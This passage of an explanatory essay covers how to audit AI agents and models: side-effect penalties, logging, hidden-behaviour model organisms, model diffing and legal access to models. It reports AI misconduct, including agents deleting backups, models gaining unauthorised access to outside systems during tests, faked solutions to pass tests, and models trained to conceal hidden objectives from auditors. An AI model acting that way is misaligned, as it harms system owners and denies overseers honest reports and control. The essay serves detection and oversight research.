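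*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σₓ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over all states *x* in the set *S* of possible states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. If its actions have predictable results, *R* is γⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of steps needed and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the agent can't get there at all, *R* is zero.

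Suppose F's world consists of one setting, which is on or off, and one backup, which exists or is gone. Switching the setting takes one step in either direction. Deleting the backup also takes one step, but nothing can restore it. With γ = 0.9 and a baseline in which the setting is on and the backup exists, the values of *R* are:

| State to reach | From the baseline | After switching the setting off | After deleting the backup |
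|---|---|---|---|
| On, backup exists | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Off, backup exists | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| On, backup gone | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Off, backup gone | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Switching the setting has a penalty of (0.1 + 0.09)/4 = 0.0475, and deleting the backup has a penalty of (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475. The penalty for the irreversible change is ten times as large, although nobody told the agent that backups are important. But the measure doesn't reflect how much people care about each change. Switching off a login limit is easy to reverse, so unless the model of the world includes thieves, the penalty is small even if thieves break in an hour later.

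Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), uses a set of other goals instead of a list of states. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

penalty = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, do nothing)|,

where *Qᵢ* is the score the agent could expect on goal *i* if it pursued that goal from then on. If one goal is to restore last week's data, deleting the backup might lower the expected score from 0.9 to 0, which adds 0.9 to the penalty. Gains count as well. If F gave itself administrator rights and its expected score on some goal rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty would increase by 0.7. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it wouldn't penalise that gain. In small grid worlds, the method avoided side effects even with randomly generated goals.

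### Changed compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline, and each of the obvious choices can give an agent a bad incentive.

One way to penalize an agent for side effects is to compare the final state with the state at the start of the run. But if a colleague deletes an old file while the agent is working, the agent gets the penalty, so it has a reason to stop colleagues from doing their jobs.

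Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue some files from a scheduled deletion. Without the agent, the files would be gone, so their survival counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent may be able to lower its penalty by deleting the files after it collects the reward for rescuing them.

A third option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, as the formula for attainable utility preservation does. The agent has no reason to delete the rescued files, because doing nothing would leave them in place. But it may also have no reason to clean up. If it switches off the login limit to run a test, it receives one penalty. Leaving the limit off adds no further penalty, while switching it back on could add a second.

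Comparing files before and after a run uses the starting state as the baseline. This works fairly well in a sandbox where nobody else is active, although programs still create temporary files there. Do and colleagues filter out such files and manually inspect some of the other changes. On a busy server, an auditor could run an identical copy of the server without the agent and compare the two at the end, but the copy would need to receive the same traffic.

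VeriHarm-Bench, SABER and *Overeager Coding Agents* score agents with tests and rules written for particular kinds of damage, not with either formula. SABER also uses a language model as a judge. The formulas are hard to apply to a real computer. Just thirty files, each either present or deleted, have 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible states. Attainable utility preservation doesn't require a list of states, but it needs a reliable estimate of how every action affects every other goal.

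Some file systems can undo an agent's changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents one that gives the agent a summary of all file changes after each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. The system was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage, such as deleting source files. No agent reliably prevented the damage without the system, but agents using it sometimes noticed the damage without being told to look for it and restored the files. Snapshots cannot undo actions outside the file system, such as sending an email.

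### Is a side effect just an output that nobody recorded?

One could object that E and F never gave the same output, because everything F did began as text from its model, including the command that deleted the backup. If "output" includes every command, their outputs differ, and side effects are not a separate kind of difference.

The objection is largely right for agents like these. The developer called the two results the same only because they looked at nothing but the test suite. A fuller record of what F did would have shown the difference.

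But a record of commands doesn't show their effects. Two agents can issue the same command and cause different damage if their surroundings differ. For example, "run tidy" might delete nothing in one folder and a year of backups in another. Some effects also come later. If F had scheduled a job to delete old files every Sunday, the log would contain the scheduling command, but a comparison on Friday would find the new job and no missing files. A useful record therefore includes the state of the system before the run, the results of the commands and the later effects of any scheduled jobs.

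The record also has to cover every way an agent can act. Qu and colleagues found that a log of shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) missed file reads and edits made with the agents' built-in tools, so they added each product's own event log and compared the files before and after. The log should also be kept where the agent can't edit or delete it, since an agent that deletes unneeded files might delete the log too.

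More logging can have its own side effect. If the developer records the full output of every command, F's database password ends up in a second file. Software can replace known secrets with labels before saving the log, so readers can see that a password appeared but not what it was.

A complete log is useful only if someone searches it properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those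 and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. It would not have reviewed any transcript that lacked the signs used in the scan.

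## Which observations should an audit require?

Every extra observation takes auditors time and may expose a company's secrets, so an audit should require it only if it helps them reach the right verdict. Researchers can test whether an observation helps by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can use the observation to find it. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

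### Does more access help auditors find hidden behaviour?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a public model, such as flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. The trained models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team then trained them not to. A milder method had them imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and a stronger one also penalised the original admissions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

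The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and write its background instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. After about 25,000 tokens of investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model in each set-up. These are some of the results:

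| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the reply, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | black-box | 30.9% |
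| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts at once, which the agent rarely did well on its own.

The study included five white-box tools. Two used steering vectors. The other three were the logit lens, which translates mid-network activations into the words they make more likely; a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into many labelled features; and an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations. With milder concealment, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models and changed it by less than one percentage point on the conversation-trained models. With stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

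White-box tools helped a lot in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, in 8 with the SAE and in 14 with the activation oracle, but two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the agent had this model write user messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used that clue to find the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

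Informative output didn't always help the agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. One model faked its solutions to programming problems by writing the test answers into them. The SAE showed features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, might do better with the same output.

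The overall figures also overstate the advantage of black-box tools. Raw text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, which had learned their behaviour from that kind of text. On conversation-trained models with stronger concealment, average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best black-box tools also need an interface that lets the auditor skip the chat format or write the start of a reply, which a commercial service may not offer. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. An audit could count as successful even if it included nine wrong guesses.

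### How much depends on the planted model?

If a model explains its behaviour truthfully, an auditor can simply ask. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools with and without such explanations. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models gave the true rule as their reason, some gave no reason, and others gave a false one. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

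When the reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing brought no reliable benefit. The paper also proves a limit on how much any tool can raise the best achievable accuracy:

gain ≤ √(*I*/2),

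where *I* is the information, in natural units, that the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows about the model's next decision. If *I* is 0.005, for example, the gain is at most five percentage points. A tool can therefore display a great deal about a network and still be of little use to the auditor, if hardly any of it bears on the decision.

The poor result for the logit lens may partly reflect side effects of the training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of these models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, although this correlation doesn't prove that the damage caused the earlier failures. Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted biases about patients' race, age and gender in a model that answered medical questions, and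 audited 163 versions of it. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the racial bias. For the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In *AuditBench*, the two ways of planting a behaviour produced models that differed in how strongly they showed it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this difference. It used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The quirk was generally far harder to find in students distilled from these models than in their teachers. So two models with the same behaviour can give a white-box auditor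 very different chances of success, and nobody knows which of them a commercial model resembles.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor who has already examined one version of a model may only need to know what has changed in the next. Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models without a list of what to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. The first uses a language model to describe how each pair of replies differs, then groups similar descriptions. The second runs the replies through a separate model with an SAE, then picks out features that are more active for one model's text. The two methods did about equally well at predicting differences on new prompts.

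Google DeepMind cites this study as evidence that black-box diffing can compete with white-box diffing. That claim goes further than the experiment, because the SAE was applied to the model that read the replies, not to the two models being compared. *AuditBench* compares the two kinds of access more directly, but with one target model at a time. In favour of white-box diffing, Sheshadri and colleagues report that an earlier agent, which compared activations before and after fine-tuning, inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than prompt-based methods.

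Google DeepMind's diffing agent writes its prompts as it goes, for up to ten rounds, and starts from the assumption that the two models are identical. When they were identical, it rarely reported a difference. When one model had a subtle change, such as replies about 10% longer, the agent almost always did better than a similar agent that saw only the changed model. It also found a difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro that an auditor who only counted refusals would have missed. When refusing requests about weapons or violence, the older model often added a suicide helpline number, while the newer one did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

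Both teams' methods failed to find one planted behaviour, in which a version of Google's Gemma model assumed that its user was a woman. The methods reported only side effects of the model's training, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Kempf and colleagues later found that none of the replies in their data stated the assumption. The model's developers had trained it to reveal this when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, so better prompts might have exposed the assumption.

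### The case against relying on behaviour

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that regulators ask for more than behavioural tests can deliver. Seth and Sankarapu say that rules adopted since 2019 increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and has only limited catastrophic capabilities. Developers mostly respond with test results and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that suppresses a hidden objective during the tests leaves the same record as a model without one, so by the verifiability principle the record can't establish whether a hidden objective exists. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for claims about bias and robustness, and for showing that a capability is present.

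For each law or guideline *i*, they define an audit gap as a case where *Vᵢ*, the level of access independent evaluators can usually get, is below *Aᵢ*, the level the accepted evidence requires. They coded 21 laws, guidelines and other documents this way, and each of their seven main cases had a gap for at least one claim. Assigning both levels requires judgement, and the two researchers checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so the coding is more an illustration of their argument than a measurement.

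They want legal texts to say what tests of behaviour can and can't establish, and to set separate standards for claims that something hidden is absent. They also propose that evaluators who already test models before release should receive evidence about the models' internals. In their pilot scheme, a developer makes a testable claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supplies three kinds of evidence:

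1. A probe that detects relevant requests from the activations. It must score at least 0.95 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.
2. An ablation experiment that identifies the components on which the refusals depend. The effect must be at least 1.5 standard deviations.
3. A comparison showing that the probe's signal or those components emerged during safety training.

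An independent evaluator then repeats the work in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps the model's weights confidential. The compute limit is set in advance, perhaps at one day on a single high-end chip, and the evaluator publishes the result even if it doesn't confirm the original evidence.

This could show that a model's refusals depend on a specific mechanism and aren't just a pattern in the test results. But the scheme can't establish the claims that motivated it, such as "the model has no hidden objective", because it applies only to claims that an evaluator can decide on a set of test prompts. A probe for requests about biological weapons, for example, won't reveal an objective that nobody has thought of.

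Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if pilots showed that internal evidence distinguishes safe from unsafe models no better than good behavioural tests. *AuditBench* offers some early support for that outcome, because its best tools were black-box. But no tool worked well on its hardest models, so the results cast more doubt on current white-box methods than on the argument that behavioural tests are insufficient.

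### Objections to deeper access

Internal evidence can be ambiguous, as with the tiny XOR network that passed causal tests for two different algorithms. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, since regulators might replace weak evidence about behaviour with equally weak evidence about mechanisms. They reply that they ask for three experiments so that no single one decides the outcome. If evaluators can't reproduce the results, Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to narrow the claims that developers are asked to support. The three experiments aren't fully independent, though, because the third depends on a signal or components that the developer found in the first two.

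Some researchers would use AI control instead of trying to determine a model's objectives. AI control limits the damage a model can do, whatever its objectives, through monitoring and restrictions. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits risk only as long as the safeguards hold, and that laws often require information about the model itself. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, reports disagreement over whether control and the monitoring of actions will be enough to prevent harm.

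Deeper access also creates security risks. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluations could let attackers steal or tamper with a model. They would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site but consider this infeasible for now. Evaluators could instead run their own analyses on the model without being able to copy its weights. Contracts and secure enclaves can add protection, and other industries already manage similar risks. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and relevant data. According to Seth and Sankarapu, enclaves can already handle some internal tests on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full tests have prohibitive overhead on models with more than about 400 billion.

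Inspection takes skilled work as well as computing time. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their SAE and activation oracle in several stages before an agent could use it. Tlaie and Farrell suggest starting with the most advanced models or the most dangerous uses, which would limit the total cost. Auditors can also save money by using only the access each claim requires, since many claims can be checked without activations.

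Another objection is that a signal may stop being informative once developers train against it. In Google's experiment with pressure on the chain of thought, for example, the share of hacks missing from the text roughly tripled. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe without changing what drives its behaviour. Auditors can make this harder by keeping their probes secret and building them after the developer has fixed the weights.

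Keeping an audit's tests secret doesn't help much if the developer can keep submitting new versions of a model. Suppose an audit wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. If a developer submits 20 unsafe versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An audit report should therefore state how many versions the developer submitted.

### What can outside auditors obtain today?

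According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only black-box access, whereas a company's own teams may see everything inside the model. Even those teams don't see the whole run record. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that different organisations may supply the model, host it and build the product around it, and each can generally see only the parts it manages.

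The EU has a legal power to go further. Article 92 of its AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026, allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the office can use this power when a company has supplied insufficient information or when a scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Companies that refuse access face fines.

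The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. These requests produce documents and answers from the company, which provide less than an evaluation of the model would. The office also has limited capacity, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

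An evaluator needs a model's weights, or a way to run experiments on them, to fine-tune a copy or ablate a component, so it matters whether the Commission can demand them. A draft of the detailed rules listed model weights and hosting infrastructure as well as APIs and source code, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The opening of the final regulation, published on EUR-Lex, restates the wording of Article 92, which mentions source code but not weights. Article 92 gives these powers to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a private auditor or a customer can't use it to demand access.

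California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on disclosure and incident reporting. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu note that SB 53 dropped this requirement. Under SB 53, an outside auditor can therefore read what companies publish but has no comparable right to examine the model.

Under voluntary arrangements, AISI and the non-profit evaluators METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI test some models before release. Seth and Sankarapu describe the resulting evidence as overwhelmingly behavioural. These arrangements can give evaluators more access than the law requires, but the developer decides what to share.

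An auditor without access to a closed model could study a public one instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on eleven models from four families by removing parts of the input one at a time to see which affected each answer. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which parts affected it, although the gap narrowed when the researchers took the correct answer into account. Attention patterns were very similar across models but only weakly predicted which parts of the input affected the answer. Auditors can use a public model to get ideas for what to test in a closed one, but evidence about the public model's internals doesn't automatically apply to the closed model.

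### Matching claims to observations

The minimum observation an audit should require depends on what the claim is about. For some claims, a log or a few lines of code could be enough, and these can be easier to obtain and more useful than activations.

| Claim | Least observation that could support it | Who can make it now | What would remain unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are accurate | Marked answers to a random sample of real requests, with missing answers counted | The customer, or an auditor with black-box access and a sample of requests | Rare requests, deliberate attacks and later versions of the model |
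| The cost is bounded | An enforced limit that covers retries, and usage records for individual runs | The provider. Customers can check their own bills and limits. | Whether the provider counts hidden tokens correctly |
| The run always ends | The code that enforces a limit on the whole run, including restarts | Whoever operates the agent, and auditors who receive the code | Whether the run ends with an answer, and whether the answer is right |
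| Nothing else was changed | A log that the agent can't edit, and a comparison of the system before and after the run | The owner of the computer, and auditors with the owner's permission | Changes to outside services and delayed effects |
| A capability is absent | Serious attempts to bring it out, both by prompting and by fine-tuning a copy | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public. The Commission may be able to request access. | Whether better prompts or more training would succeed |
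| There is no hidden objective | Training data and records, a broad search of behaviour, and tests of internals, though even all of these together are not proof | Mainly the developer. The Commission may be able to request parts of this evidence. | Objectives that the search missed |

Only the first claim is about answers alone. Reading the code that enforces the limit is a better way to check that a run always ends than running more tests, which could miss a rare endless run. An auditor who can read that code doesn't need to see the model's weights.

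Determined prompting can be enough to support the claim that a capability is absent if users can't access the weights or fine-tune the model. Otherwise, the auditor also has to fine-tune a copy, because the model may relearn the skill quickly, as one of the two matched students did with Korean.

Training data can reveal hidden objectives better than conversation can. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage harmful acts that favoured one politician, but only for users who already held certain extreme views. Under those conditions, the models did so about 70% of the time. Five simple black-box techniques never exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician it favoured, and the best of them succeeded in 17% of attempts when the auditor did know. A language model that read samples of the training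 data could pick out the harmful examples, although its precision fell as their share of the data shrank. The study didn't test white-box tools.

An audit that includes reading the training data can still miss problems, because a dishonest insider could leave the harmful files out of the auditor's copy. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend recording which data went into a model and where it came from, but they consider methods for auditing both data and models significantly underdeveloped. The data may also look harmless, as it did when a preference for owls passed from a teacher model to a student model through lists of numbers.

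An auditor who finds no hidden objective should therefore report how good the search was. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and the search finds hidden objectives as rarely as the agent did on the hardest *AuditBench* models, 22.2% of the time. Even if the search never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability only from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.778) / (0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

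Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden objective. If a search that detects 90% of hidden objectives finds nothing, that probability falls to about 1%. Auditors can estimate a search's detection rate by running it on models with planted objectives, but they would need to plant them by several training methods, since the method strongly affects how hard an objective is to find.
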